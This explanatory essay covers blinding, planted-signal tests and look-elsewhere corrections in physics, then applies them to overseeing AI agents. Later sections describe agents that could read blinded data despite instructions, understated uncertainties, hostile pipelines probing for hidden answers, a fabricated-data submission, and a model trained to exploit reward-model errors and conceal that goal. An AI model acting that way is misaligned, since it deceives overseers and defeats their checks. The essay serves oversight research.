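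At Fermilab, the clock that timed the muons had a nominal rate of 40 million ticks a second, but people outside the collaboration set it to a slightly different rate. For the first result, in 2021, the Fermilab physicists Greg Bock and Joseph Lykken kept the actual rate secret. If the clock ran slow by 30 parts per million, an analyst who assumed the nominal rate would get a muon frequency 30 parts per million too high. The disagreement with theory that physicists were testing was only a little over 2 parts per million, so nobody could tell from the data whether it was still there.

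The collaboration published its final result in June 2025, with an uncertainty of 127 parts per billion. By then theorists had revised their prediction, and it no longer disagreed significantly with the measurement. Many physicists had hoped for a disagreement during the analysis, but the secret clock makes it unlikely that this hope affected the measured value.

### Counts and partial samples

Physicists who count events can hide the answer by changing the data, since they cannot easily add an offset to the answer itself. The Sudbury Neutrino Observatory in Canada measured the flow of neutrinos from the Sun by counting neutrons that the neutrinos release. To hide the count, its physicists included an unknown number of neutrons produced by cosmic rays and removed an unknown 20% to 40% of all events. They undid both changes shortly before publication. The result was 4.90 million neutrinos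 per square centimetre per second, which agreed well with the 5.09 million from an earlier phase of the experiment.

A simpler method is to develop the analysis on a small random part of the data and then apply it unchanged to the rest. If a threshold happens to favour a random fluctuation in the small sample, that will have almost no effect on the remaining data. Klein and Roodman recommend leaving the first sample out of the final result if it exceeds about 30% of the data. In one search, physicists on the gravitational-wave experiment LIGO used a 10% sample and then discarded that sample.

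On its own, this method protects only against tuning to random fluctuations. Systematic errors also affect the small sample, so analysts who see it can still adjust how they handle those errors until they like the answer.

### What blinding misses, and whether it is worth the trouble

Blinding does not correct a wrong method that analysts apply honestly. If they leave a process out of their background estimate, the estimate is wrong whether or not they can see the result. They may also unblind the data and find events that clearly come from a background nobody had considered. Klein and Roodman say analysts can then either keep the events and accept a weaker result, or add a condition that excludes them and work out how the late change affects the statistics.

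Hiding data can also delay a discovery. The physicist Burton Richter told Klein and Roodman about a search for a rare pion decay in which his group concentrated on reducing background, because an earlier experiment had found that fewer than one in a million pions decayed this way. Then they heard that physicists at CERN had seen the decay at a rate of about one in 10,000. When they looked at the relevant part of their own data, they found the signal, which they could have seen on the first day. BaBar physicists discovered a new particle, the D*sJ(2317), in an analysis that was not blind. *Statistical Issues in Particle Physics*, an account of BaBar's statistical practice, still recommends extreme caution with such exploratory work because it has often misled people.

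*Blind analysis in Physics experiments* (Golub, 2023) starts from Klein and Roodman's review but reaches a different conclusion about the appeal of blinding. Golub traces the practice to experiments on people, whose responses can change when they pick up clues from the experimenter. He adds that even double-blind trials proved inadequate where drug companies were involved, so researchers also had to register trials in advance.

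Klein and Roodman's older review partly explains why physics might need blinding, a remedy designed for human subjects, even though muons cannot pick up clues. The bias that worried Dunnington was in the analyst. The review would not settle the matter for a sceptic who thinks the historical evidence is weak, and its argument is closer to a case for taking a precaution. An experiment may be too expensive to repeat soon, so a biased result could mislead other physicists for years, while a narrowly designed blind analysis takes some extra time.

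Golub's point about drug trials matters more for AI. Klein and Roodman's review covers only unintentional bias, but a company or an AI system with a stake in the result might deliberately get round the blinding, or repeat an analysis until it gives the desired answer and report only that run.

### Changes after unblinding

Physicists disagree somewhat about whether analysts may change an analysis once they have seen the result. *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* (2020) takes the strict view that the collaboration agrees beforehand to accept the result without changing any step, and that an analysis changed afterwards is not fully blind. *Statistical Issues in Neutrino Physics Analyses* describes an unwritten rule against changes, with an exception for cases where it would look stupid not to make one. Its example is a search for dark matter in which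 all candidate events appear at midnight between the first Saturday and Sunday of each month.

Klein and Roodman see no reason to publish a result known to be wrong, but they ask analysts to state which conditions they added after unblinding. The Irvine physicists went further by publishing their original gravity result even though they had improved the analysis after learning the exact weight.

Collaborations try to avoid the problem by reviewing analyses early. According to *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics*, colleagues at BaBar often reviewed an analysis and asked for changes while the result was still hidden. The analysts revealed it only when the reviewers were satisfied.

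### AI agents under a blinding rule

In 2026 physicists tried a similar procedure on AI agents. *AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics*, by Eric Moreno and colleagues, describes a framework called Just Furnish Context. A physicist provides a short description of a measurement and the location of the data, and agents built on Anthropic's Claude plan the analysis, write the code and draft the paper. For results that need blinding, the agents work in stages:

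1. They develop the analysis without the real data in the signal region. For the statistical fit, they use artificial data that match the average prediction exactly.
2. They run the fit on a random 10% of the real signal-region data, to check for obvious problems.
3. After reviewer agents have approved the work, the process stops. A physicist reads a summary and decides whether to continue, request changes or halt.
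4. If the physicist approves, the agents run the fit on all the data.

The rule in the first stage is an instruction to "never access signal region data until explicitly told unblinding is approved". A configuration file also contains a setting that changes from "false" to "true" when the physicist approves. Before the final fit, an agent checks this setting and stops if it is still "false".

This check prevents the agents from running the final step by accident, but Moreno and colleagues describe no encryption, file permissions or separate computer that would keep an agent from opening the hidden events earlier. They also acknowledge that agents tend to ignore instructions buried in a long context. They give the harmless example of an agent that keeps using the wrong kind of font size in plots, but an agent could forget the blinding rule in the same way. The human decision controls when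 the agents may officially use the data, but it cannot show that none of them has already looked.

Human physicists can often access their hidden data too, and KTeV's offset depended on their restraint. But they know why the rule exists and risk their reputations if they break it. An overseer has less reason to rely on an AI agent's restraint, and would not have to if the file were locked.

### The Higgs-to-tau result

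One of these analyses measured how often Higgs bosons decay into two tau leptons, using public CMS data from 2012. The result is a signal strength, which is 1 if the decay happens as often as the Standard Model predicts and 0 if it never happens. The fit gave 1.20 ± 1.13, which is close to the predicted value but also compatible with no signal.

The agent measured the amount of top-quark background in control regions instead of taking it from simulation, and found about 35% less than the simulation predicted. As an invented example, suppose an agent uses the simulated amount, gets a signal strength of 0.4 from the unblinded data, and only then switches to the control regions and gets 1.2. The change may well be right, because an analysis that kept the simulated amount would subtract too much background and could find too little signal. An experienced physicist might insist on the correction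 whatever the result was.

But the agent makes its change after seeing a low value, and the new value is closer to the expected one. Nobody can tell whether it would have re-examined that background if the first fit had given 1.2. With an uncertainty of 1.13, the low value is only about half a standard deviation below 1, so it is not by itself a sign of a mistake. Blinding is meant to prevent changes made after seeing the result, because a justified correction and a biased one can look the same.

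The uncertainties of the real result show how much room an agent has for such changes. The statistical uncertainty is 0.23 and the systematic uncertainty is 1.10, so a shift of 0.8 on the same collisions would be more than three times the statistical uncertainty but within the systematic one. The result therefore depends mainly on how the analyst treats the backgrounds and other systematic effects, and experimenter's bias mostly enters through those choices.

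The 10% stage offers little protection in such a case. With a tenth of the data, the statistical uncertainty would be about 0.73. If the systematic uncertainty stayed at 1.10, the total would be about 1.3, not much larger than the 1.13 from the full data. Anyone who saw the 10% result would already know most of what they could learn from the full data, and could still request changes.

Two checks in the paper would not reveal a biased choice of this kind. First, the agent's analysis agrees with the official CMS measurement in the same channel, 1.01 ± 0.41, to within 0.16 standard deviations. If the uncertainties are right and the measurements are independent, agreement this close would happen only about one time in eight, so it is partly luck. A result of 0.4 would also have been compatible with the CMS value. Second, another statistics program reproduced the 1.20 almost exactly. This makes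 a calculation error unlikely, but the program used the same background model, so it could not test whether that model is right.

A physicist cannot forget a result, but each AI agent in this framework starts without any memory of earlier work. If an agent proposes changing a background treatment after unblinding, researchers could therefore give a fresh agent both treatments and the control regions, but neither result, and ask it to choose a treatment. They would have to remove the results from every file the new agent could read.

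### Hiding the desired answer from an AI system

AI models that learn from human approval are rewarded for producing the answers people want, and an agent that can see its score can adjust its work until the score improves. Blinding might reduce both problems, but an overseer has to decide whether to hide the expected answer or the measured one. Physicists usually know what theory predicts and hide only what their own data show.

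The expected answer is hard to hide once it has been published. Gao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards AI-Agent-Accelerated Research in High-Energy Physics*, asked an AI agent to reproduce a simulated study of Higgs decays at a proposed collider. They told the agent not to use the published numbers as targets and fixed the analysis before making the formal comparison. The agent reproduced four published values to within about 2%.

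But Gao and colleagues had also told the agent to read the original paper to learn how the analysis worked, and nothing prevented it from reading the results. They call their procedure "instruction-constrained rather than formally blinded". Removing the paper would not have fully solved this, because a model may have seen a published result in training. The agreement is therefore good evidence that the agent could build the analysis, but weaker evidence that the known values did not influence its work.

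The agent then investigated why the simulated detector distorted the result, a question with no published answer. It traced the largest part of the distortion to a limit on how much activity may surround a muon. An agent cannot tune its work to an answer that nobody knows, but it can still produce an explanation that its supervisors would like. Researchers can also create artificial data with an answer that only they know. *HEP-Ex-Bench* (2026) did this to keep the answer off the web and out of training data.

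Hiding the measured answer works even when everyone knows what to expect. Suppose an AI agent is testing whether a new training method makes models more honest, and it knows that its supervisors hope so. The supervisors can randomly assign the labels A and B to the groups of models trained with and without the method, and keep the key on a computer that the agent cannot reach. The agent can then choose its tests, exclude faulty runs and estimate its uncertainties without knowing which choices favour the new method. This is equivalent to KTeV's hidden sign. The blinding fails if the agent can recognise the new models from their answers, just as BaBar's physicists could have read their result from a plot.

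An offset on the agent's display would be less secure, because an agent with the raw data can calculate the real answer itself. The Muon g-2 clock is the better model, because an analyst with access to every data file still lacked the number needed to interpret the data.

AI agents also make it possible to measure experimenter's bias, which Klein and Roodman considered impossible for people. Researchers could give the same data to 200 copies of an agent and tell half to expect a value of 0 and half to expect 2. If the results of single runs scattered by 0.5, the difference between the two group averages would have an uncertainty of about 0.07, so a bias of 0.2 would be visible. Neither of the 2026 studies made this comparison, so they show that agents can work under a blinding rule but not how much bias the rule prevents.

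### Hiding the author or the conclusion from the judge

An overseer can also hide information from whoever judges the work. BaBar's reviewers approved a method before anyone knew the result. Reviewers of AI research could likewise ask an agent for its complete method and run it on the hidden data only after approving it. They could not then be lenient because they liked the conclusion. The agent would also have less opportunity to flatter them, since it would not know the conclusion either.

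Hiding who wrote a piece of work could help when reviewers trust one AI system more than another, or when a model has to judge its own work and others' work together. Even with the name removed, a model may recognise its own style. Reviewers can also influence one another, so one of the reviewer agents in Just Furnish Context did not receive earlier reviews.

These methods work only if the overseer can separate an output's method from its result. Physicists usually can, because they can write all the analysis code before they see the data. An argument about whether an AI system is safe often can't be separated this way, because the reasoning reveals the conclusion. Reviewers could ask a model to argue for both conclusions without revealing which one it originally reached, but they would still know which conclusion they preferred.

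Klein and Roodman know of no blinding technique that works when people identify signals by inspecting events one at a time, because the inspection is itself the decision. An overseer who accepts an AI system's arguments when they seem convincing has the same problem. The overseer can hide the author's name, but would have to write down a procedure for judging the arguments in advance before blinding could protect the rest of the judgment.

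## Planting known answers to test the whole analysis

Blinding keeps the analysts' preferences out of a method, but it doesn't show that the method works. An unbiased analysis can still miss a signal or misjudge its size. Physicists check for this with an injection test, in which somebody outside the analysis plants a signal of known size and the analysts have to find it and estimate its size.

Most injection tests use software alone. Analysts add simulated signals to recorded data and count how many their program recovers. If it recovers 800 of 1,000 signals of a given strength, its efficiency at that strength is 80%, with an uncertainty of about 1.3 percentage points. Such a test takes few resources, but it covers only the program, so it can't reveal a fault in the detector or show how people will decide whether to believe what the program finds.

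### Moving the mirrors

The LIGO experiment detects gravitational waves, which are ripples in space that come from events such as merging black holes. It has observatories in the US states of Washington and Louisiana. Each observatory has two arms 4 km long, and a passing wave changes their lengths by far less than the width of a proton.

*Validating gravitational-wave detections* (Biwer, Barker and colleagues, 2016) describes how physicists imitate a gravitational wave. They shine an extra laser on the mirror at the end of one arm of the detector and vary its power, so that the pressure of the light moves the mirror as a wave would. The fake signal passes through the whole system, from the mirror to the final analysis. A sensor measures the extra laser's reflected light, so the physicists know what they planted to within a few percent.

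This hardware test can expose errors that a software test would miss, such as a wrong sign in one detector's calibration. It also shows whether any sensor monitoring the surroundings responds to the mirror's movement. If one did, physicists might mistake a real wave for a disturbance and discard it. Unlike a real wave, the laser pushes on a hanging mirror, but this difference matters only at high frequencies.

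### The Big Dog

In LIGO's early years, a small team sometimes planted signals without telling their colleagues. LIGO's account describes the best-known case, from a 2009–2010 observing run with the Virgo detector in Italy. The analysts agreed beforehand that the team could plant any number of signals, including none. The team put the answer in a sealed envelope.

On 16 September 2010 both LIGO observatories recorded a strong signal that rose in frequency, as the waves from two merging black holes should. It seemed to come from the constellation Canis Major, so physicists called it the Big Dog. They knew it might be a fake, but they asked astronomers to point telescopes at the area and began to work out how often noise could produce such a signal.

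Abadie, Abbott and colleagues (2011) explain the calculation in *Search for Gravitational Waves from Low Mass Compact Binary Coalescence*. Physicists shift one observatory's data in time relative to the other's and repeat the search. A real wave reaches both sites almost simultaneously, so any match in the shifted data must be a coincidence. By using every possible multiple of a five-second shift, they turned four months of data into the equivalent of 200,000 years. They found five coincidences at least as strong as the candidate, or one in 40,000 years. They had searched six categories of event, which raised the rate to about one in 7,000 years. Even this estimate was cautious, because all five coincidences paired the candidate's own signal at one site with noise at the other.

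A committee checked the work, the physicists prepared a paper announcing the discovery, and the collaborations voted unanimously that the evidence was sufficient. On 14 March 2011, in front of about 300 people, they opened the envelope and learned that the signal was fake.

The analysts had found the planted signal but seemed to have misidentified its source. They had favoured two black holes in Canis Major, while the envelope listed a black hole and a neutron star in another part of the sky. Within hours, physicists traced both discrepancies to the injection software, which used an outdated model of the wave and had a sign error for one detector. Once they allowed for these errors, the analysis gave the right values. The analysts had correctly described the signal the detectors received, and the answer key was wrong. Planted answers therefore have to be checked as carefully as the work graded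 against them.

An earlier exercise was less successful. According to *Search for Gravitational Waves from Compact Binary Coalescence* (2010), the team happened to plant a signal while the ground was shaking at one observatory. The analysts' rules rejected that period, so the signal was missing from their main list of candidates. They learned about the planted signal before examining the rejected periods, so nobody knows whether they would have found it unaided.

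Knowing that a signal might be fake also changed how people treated real data. Slides from LIGO (2017) present planted signals as a remedy for confirmation bias, because physicists who hoped for a discovery had a reason to doubt it, and those inclined to dismiss a candidate as a fake had to consider that it might be real. When the first real gravitational wave arrived in 2015, many suspected another test. The physicist Keith Riles recalls a colleague asking for confirmation that nobody had planted it.

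LIGO made no secret injections in that run, and Biwer and colleagues reported no plans for more. One drawback of secret injections is the time and effort they take, which *Gravitational Waves* (2012) calls extreme in the case of the Big Dog exercise. That exercise also tested only whether hundreds of people would accept a good signal. Testing whether they would reject a detector fault that looked like a signal would have required planting one.

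### Salting dark matter data

Physicists searching for dark matter, the invisible matter that seems to make up most of the universe's mass, use a related method called salting. *Recommended conventions for reporting results from direct dark matter searches* (2021) defines it as adding fake signal events to the data without telling the analysts which events are fake or how many there are. Unlike a hidden signal box, salting lets analysts look at all the data while they develop their selection, so they may notice detector faults that affect only the signal region. They still cannot tune the selection to the true number of candidates.

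The LUX experiment in South Dakota used 250 kg of liquid xenon to detect particles striking xenon atoms. Each collision produces two pulses of light, and their relative size shows whether the particle struck an electron or a nucleus. Dark matter should mostly strike nuclei. *Sub-GeV Dark Matter Searches and Electric Field Studies* (2019) describes how LUX physicists took pulses from calibration data they had set aside, combined them to imitate collisions with nuclei, and added about 100 of these fakes to the real data. One person kept the list of fakes secret. *New constraints on cosmic ray-boosted dark matter from the LUX-ZEPLIN experiment* (2025) reports that physicists on LZ, the successor to LUX, also added fake events to their data, a practice called salting, in a run that began in 2023.

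Analysts must not be able to tell which events are fake. On another experiment, CDMSlite, physicists replaced real events with fakes instead of adding fakes, because the data format numbers events in sequence. *Search for Low-Mass Dark Matter with CDMSlite Using a Profile Likelihood Fit* (2018) explains that a program chose the number of fakes, 393, at random from between 280 and 840. The physicists restored the original events before the final fit.

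Salting can also conceal problems. *Results from a search for dark matter in the complete LUX exposure* (Akerib, Alsum and colleagues, 2016) reports two groups of faulty events that the LUX physicists noticed only after removing the salt and had to exclude with conditions added after unblinding. A few odd events probably attract less attention when analysts know that many of the surrounding events are fake.

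### The LHC Olympics

LIGO and LUX physicists knew roughly what their signal would look like, whereas *The LHC Olympics 2020* (Kasieczka, Nachman and colleagues, 2021) tested methods for finding particles that nobody has predicted. The organisers gave competing teams a practice dataset with labelled signal events, then three unlabelled datasets of simulated collisions. The teams had to decide whether each unlabelled dataset contained a new particle and, if so, describe it. The organisers changed the simulation settings between datasets, and used a different program for the one without a signal, because real background never matches a simulation exactly.

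| Dataset | Hidden content | Blind entries | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 834 signal events among a million, from a particle of 3,823 GeV | 9 | 4 gave about the right mass, and 1 of these also got the other properties right |
| 2 | No signal | 5 | 4 reported a particle, and 1 correctly reported none |
| 3 | 3,200 signal events from a particle of 4,200 GeV that decays in two ways | 5 | None found it: 4 reported something else and 1 reported nothing |

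The second dataset was the most informative, because a method that always reports a particle would have looked good on the first. Three of the four methods that raised a false alarm on the second dataset also reported a wrong particle in the third. The organisers had deliberately made the third dataset's signal hard to find, so that anyone who found only one of the two decays would not see a significant excess.

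Even the successes on the first dataset are uncertain. One of the four correct masses came from a network whose developer later wrote that it might not have picked up any real signal. Another team's network gave masses of 3,500, 500 and 100 GeV, the same as in the practice data, so it had apparently learned that example rather than how to find new particles. A third team searched by hand and flagged a bump that the organisers had accidentally created through a simulation setting. Each dataset had only one hidden answer, so it is hard to distinguish skill from luck.

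### Sealed datasets for AI agents

*HEP-Ex-Bench*, published in November 2026 by Andrzej Novák, Yiyang Zhao and colleagues, solves this problem by testing each analysis on many hidden answers. It is a benchmark for AI agents that carry out complete physics analyses. Published values are a weak test because agents may have already seen them. Expert review takes too long, and agents may be able to fool an AI reviewer.

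The test has four steps:

1. The agent receives a task, a simulation with standard detector settings, and a public dataset that looks like real data. It has up to 7.5 hours and may read published methods on the web.
2. It delivers a pipeline, which is a program that runs the whole analysis without further help.
3. The researchers freeze the pipeline and run it, with no network access, on sealed datasets that the agent has never seen.
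4. They compare the results with the planted values and with those of a reference analysis that experts built from published methods.

The sealed datasets come from the full CMS simulation, but the researchers change the correct answer in each. The Higgs boson might have a mass of 115 GeV instead of the real 125, or be absent. They also alter the simulated detector, for example by shifting particle energies or making it miss more particles. An agent that writes 125 into its program, or tunes its corrections to the public dataset, will get most of the sealed datasets wrong.

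One task measures the mass and production rate of the Higgs boson, with 40 sealed datasets, and another measures its width, with 30. The other two tasks are calibrations of the kind physicists use to correct simulations, one for electrons and muons and one for jets.

### Scoring an answer and its uncertainty

For each sealed dataset, the penalty for a measured value is

Δ = ln(σ / σ_ref) + (z² − 1) / 2,

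where σ is the uncertainty of the agent's analysis, σ_ref is that of the reference, and z is the pull, the agent's error divided by σ. The first term rewards precision and the second penalises errors that are large compared with the uncertainty. The researchers average Δ over the datasets and convert the average into a score of e^(−2Δ). If σ equals σ_ref, the penalties are:

| Pull | Penalty Δ | Score if this were the average |
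|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1 − 1) / 2 = 0 | 100% |
| 2 | (4 − 1) / 2 = 1.5 | 5% |
| 3 | (9 − 1) / 2 = 4 | 0.03% |

A single bad result lowers the score much less. One pull of 3 among 40 datasets adds 0.1 to the average penalty and reduces the score by about 18%.

An agent does best, on average, by stating its true uncertainty. Suppose its typical error equals σ_ref. If it states σ_ref, z² averages 1 and the penalty is zero. If it states a third of σ_ref, the first term falls by 1.1 but the second rises to 4, so the penalty is 2.9 and the score is 0.3%. If it states three times σ_ref, the penalty is about 0.65 and the score is 27%. An analysis that correctly reports an uncertainty twice the reference's scores 25%, the same as the reference would score with a quarter of the data.

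A small error in the same direction on every dataset could be mistaken for ordinary scatter, so the researchers add a term that penalizes error in the combined result. If every result is too high by half its uncertainty, the combination of 40 datasets is wrong by about 3.2 standard deviations, and the extra term doubles the penalty for the bias. Other terms check the method, for instance whether the agent's statistical model fits the data and includes the standard systematic uncertainties.

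The test needs many datasets because a flawed analysis can outscore the reference by chance on a single one. In a simplified simulation of the test, some flawed analyses did so up to 35% of the time with one dataset. With ten datasets, this fell to at most about 3%, and with twenty, to under 0.5%.

### How the agents did

The researchers tested eleven models. Each model attempted every task nine times, three times with each of three sets of instructions, for a total of 99 sessions per task. Averaged over the tasks, Gemini 4 Argon reached 60% of the reference score, GPT 6 Astra 38% and Claude Opus 5.5 31%. No model with downloadable weights exceeded 10%.

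More detailed instructions, including an expert's plan, did not seem to help. The same model with the same instructions could do very well or very badly, as when three sessions of Claude Opus 5.5 on the Higgs mass task scored between 8% and 89%. A model's average score therefore doesn't reliably predict the quality of any one piece of its work, and an overseer would do better to test the pipeline they intend to use. They could run it on sealed datasets first and, if it passes, run it unchanged on the real data.

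Agents understated their uncertainties far more often than they overstated them. Their stated uncertainties were often as small as those of the expert reference analysis, but their errors were larger. A reader who saw only the final numbers would have thought these analyses were as good as the expert one. Many of the worst Higgs mass analyses also failed a test of how well their model fit the data. This test doesn't require a planted answer, so physicists can also use it on real data.

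Six sessions, all by Gemini 4 Argon on the jet calibration, scored higher than the reference. Their corrections for the jet energy scale were about as close to the truth as the reference's, and their uncertainties were about half as large. The researchers explain that the reference's uncertainties mainly allow for flaws in the physics simulation, and the sealed datasets don't contain such flaws. The agents were therefore right to be more confident on these datasets, though the experts' larger uncertainties might be justified on real collisions.

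### Testing the test with bad work

The researchers also wrote ten hostile pipelines to check that the system isolates what it runs. These tried, for example, to read the hidden answers or connect to the network. The researchers made nine flawed analyses as well, most of them by changing one thing in the reference. On the Higgs mass task, an analysis that skipped the lepton calibration earned 4% of the reference score, and two that reported a memorised or constant value earned less than 1%.

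But an analysis that understated its uncertainties threefold still scored 34%, and one that overstated them threefold scored 88%. The formula above would give 0.3% and 27%. The scores are higher because the researchers calculate the main penalty by repeating the fit themselves with the statistical model the pipeline delivers, rather than using the numbers it reports. In these two submissions, the model was sound and only the reported uncertainties were wrong.

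A separate term penalises an understated uncertainty. It is half the logarithm of the factor by which the reported uncertainty falls below the refitted one. For a factor of three, the score is multiplied by e^(−2 × 0.5 × ln 3), or one third, which is close to the observed 34%. This term does not penalise an overstated uncertainty, and the paper does not break down the 12% that the overstated submission lost.

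This is a reasonable way to grade an analysis if the grader can inspect its model, but it is too lenient if the grader has only the report. Understating an uncertainty by a factor of three makes a 1.7 sigma excess look like a 5 sigma discovery. An overseer who receives only an answer and a stated confidence, without a model to refit, should therefore apply the full penalty to the stated numbers.

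Averaging can also make dishonest work look acceptable. On the lepton calibration task, a submission with fabricated data scored 69%. The score averages four groups of corrections, so a submission that ruins only one of them can keep up to three quarters of the credit. The individual pulls did reveal the tampered corrections. An overseer who cares about honesty should check the worst component as well as the total.

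### Grading a better solver

Planting a known answer is often much easier than finding it. The researchers can set the Higgs mass to 115 GeV by changing a number, but measuring it from the resulting collisions takes a full analysis. They can therefore grade an agent that is better at the analysis than they are. An expert reviewing one of the six winning jet calibrations might have objected that its uncertainties were too small, but comparison with the planted values showed that they were large enough for those datasets.

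Planting known answers is useful for scalable oversight because the grader does not have to follow the solver's reasoning or be able to do the task. But somebody has to create a realistic problem with a known answer. This is possible for many measurements, for finding bugs in software and for detecting tampering in data. It is much harder for a question such as whether a plan for controlling a future AI system would work, because nobody knows how to construct a realistic scenario in which the answer is known. An overseer could plant an error in an argument for such a plan, but that would only test whether a reviewer finds errors of that kind, and the plan could fail for a reason nobody thought of.

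The results also depend on how realistic the simulation is. All the sealed datasets come from the simulation of one experiment and differ mainly in the signal and the detector's response. Novák and colleagues suggest adding datasets from other simulation programs, which would test whether an analysis is robust to errors in the physics model. They also note that human experts still decide which properties to vary and by how much. An agent can therefore pass every test and still fail on a variation the experts left out. The researchers keep the details secret because an agent that learned which variations to expect could prepare for only those.

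### Planted objectives in language models

AI safety researchers have used the same idea to test audits of language models. Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it. The objective was to exploit errors in reward models, the automated graders that developers use in training. The researchers first trained the model on invented documents that described dozens of these errors, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate. Then they trained it to exploit some of the errors, and it began to exploit others that it had only read about. They also trained it not to admit to the objective.

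Three teams could examine the model's internal workings and its training data, and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth could only talk to the model and did not find it. This suggests that access matters a great deal, but because only one team lacked it, some of the difference could be due to the team. The exercise also used only one model, which had a hidden objective, so it could not show how often the same teams would wrongly report one in an ordinary model. The first dataset of the LHC Olympics had the same limitation.

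Researchers have since automated these audits. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), Anthropic researchers gave the same model to AI agents. Single agents found the objective in 13% of attempts, and combining the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. *AuditBench* (2026) extends the test to 56 models with 14 kinds of planted behaviour, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country. With that many cases, researchers can compare auditing tools by their success rates, much as physicists measure an efficiency from many injected signals.

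### Do planted flaws resemble natural ones?

A detection efficiency measured on planted signals applies to real ones only if the two are equally easy to find. The way researchers plant a behaviour appears to affect how easy it is to find. In *AuditBench*, models that learned a behaviour from invented documents were easier to audit than models that learned it from examples, and further training the models not to confess made audits harder. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder et al., 2025) found that training a model on one narrow subject changes its internal activity even on unrelated text, so researchers can often work out what the subject was. Mixing ordinary text into the training weakened these traces. An undesirable objective that develops gradually during a model's main training might not leave them.

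Suppose an overseer plants 200 flaws in a large body of AI-written code. A reviewer finds 150 of them, or 75%, along with 30 natural flaws. If natural flaws are as easy to find as planted ones, the code contained about 40 natural flaws, and 10 remain. If the reviewer finds only 30% of natural flaws, it contained about 100, and 70 remain. The statistical uncertainty on the 75% detection rate for planted flaws is only about 3 percentage points, but the difference between 10 and 70 remaining flaws is a systematic uncertainty, which planting more flaws of the same kind would not reduce.

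Physicists can check the fake particles they plant against real ones of the same kind, such as electrons from Z decays. AI researchers have few naturally occurring hidden objectives to compare with their planted ones. They could collect flaws that were discovered without an audit, such as through a user's complaint or an accident, and measure how often an audit finds them in the affected models. This would be a better guide than planted flaws alone, but still a biased one, because flaws that people find by chance are probably easier to detect than those nobody has noticed.

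## Correcting for the number of places searched

An injection test shows how often an analysis finds a signal that is present. Physicists also need to know how often chance alone will produce a convincing false signal, which depends on how many places they search. A search for a particle of unknown mass tests many possible masses, and a chance excess at any of them could look like a discovery. Physicists call this the look-elsewhere effect. The local p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce an excess at least this large at one given mass, and the global p-value is the probability that it would do so anywhere in the range. The trials factor is the global p-value divided by the local one.

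### Independent searches

If one search has a probability p of raising a false alarm, N independent searches all avoid one with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one false alarm is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^N.

At five sigma, p is 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, so a million independent searches have about a 25% chance of at least one false alarm. When N × p is small, the formula gives almost exactly N × p, and the trials factor is about N. Multiplying the smallest p-value by the number of tests is called the Bonferroni correction. *On methods for correcting for the look-elsewhere effect* (2016) gives the example of 50 independent tests, each with a three-sigma threshold. The chance of at least one false alarm is then 6.5%, compared with 0.13% for a single test.

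This correction is easy to omit by accident. Choudalakis gives the example of a histogram with 10,000 bins in *On hypothesis testing, trials factor, hypertests and the BumpHunter*. Somebody notices the most unusual bin, designs a test for that bin alone and gets a tiny p-value. The calculation is correct for that bin, but the same person would have tested a different bin if that one had fluctuated instead. The correction should therefore be based on the number of tests that could have led to a claim, including different kinds of test on the same bins.

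Choudalakis recommends a general remedy in which physicists fix a set of tests in advance, run them all on the data and note the smallest p-value. They then do the same on many simulated datasets that contain only background. The global p-value is the fraction of simulated datasets whose smallest p-value is at least as small as the one from the real data. Adding more tests makes the search sensitive to more kinds of signal, but each signal then has to be stronger to reach the same global significance.

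### Overlapping searches

Tests at neighbouring masses share many of the same events, so a thousand closely spaced tests may be equivalent to only a few dozen independent ones. The Bonferroni correction ignores this overlap, so halving the spacing between tests would double the correction while adding almost no new information. Simulation handles the overlap correctly, but Gross and Vitells (2010), in *Trial factors for the look elsewhere effect in high energy physics*, estimate that a five-sigma result needs about ten million simulated datasets. They propose a shortcut that needs far fewer.

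At each mass, physicists calculate a test statistic q, which measures how much better a model with a signal at that mass fits the data than a model without one. If there is no signal, q at a fixed mass follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, the distribution of the square of a standard normal variable. A value of 16 therefore corresponds to a local significance of √16, or four sigma.

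Plotted against mass, q forms a curve with peaks and dips. For its highest peak to exceed a level c, the curve must either start above c at the edge of the range or cross c from below at least once. The probability of at least one crossing cannot be larger than the average number of crossings. Crossings of a high level are too rare to count, but their average number falls with the level as e^(−c/2). Physicists can therefore count crossings of a low level c₀ in a small number of simulations and extrapolate:

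global p-value ≤ P(χ²₁ > c) + N(c₀) e^(−(c − c₀)/2),

where N(c₀) is the average number of upward crossings of c₀.

Suppose the simulations average five crossings of c₀ = 0.5, and the highest peak in the real data is c = 16. The first term is 0.00006 and the second is 5 × e^(−7.75), or 0.00215. The global p-value is therefore at most about 0.0022, and the trials factor is about 35. These probabilities count deficits as well as excesses. Physicists looking only for excesses halve both the local and global p-values, which leaves the trials factor unchanged. The halved global p-value, 0.0011, corresponds to 3.1 sigma, down from four sigma before the correction.

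The same five crossings give these results for other peaks:

| Local significance | Trials factor | Global significance |
|---|---|---|
| 3 sigma | 27 | 1.8 sigma |
| 4 sigma | 35 | 3.1 sigma |
| 5 sigma | 43 | 4.2 sigma |

The trials factor grows with the significance, so physicists cannot calculate it once and apply it to every excess. Gross and Vitells explain that the mass range behaves like several independent regions, and that the fit also adjusts the mass within each region to best match the fluctuation.

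They tested the method on an invented search for a bump on a smooth background. A hundred simulations gave an average of 4.34 crossings, and the formula then closely matched about a million simulations for high peaks. Ananiev and Read (2022), in *Gaussian Process-based calculation of look-elsewhere trials factor*, repeated the count with a million simulations and got 4.31. They warn that the formula can greatly overstate the global p-value of small excesses. They also found that calculating q at masses too far apart misses crossings, which makes the trials factor too small.

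Physicists have to choose which range of masses to count, because the formula does not specify it. Doubling the range roughly doubles the number of crossings, so a team that chose its range after seeing an excess could shrink the correction by picking a narrow one. The formula also leaves out other teams' searches, which are one reason for the five-sigma convention.

### The 750 GeV excess

In December 2015, ATLAS and CMS physicists presented searches for new particles that decay into two photons. ATLAS had an excess near 750 GeV with a local significance of 3.6 sigma. Correcting for the range of masses searched reduced this to a global significance of 2.0 sigma, which corresponds to a trials factor of about 140. CMS had a smaller excess at almost the same mass, with a local significance of 2.6 sigma and a global significance of about 1.2 sigma.

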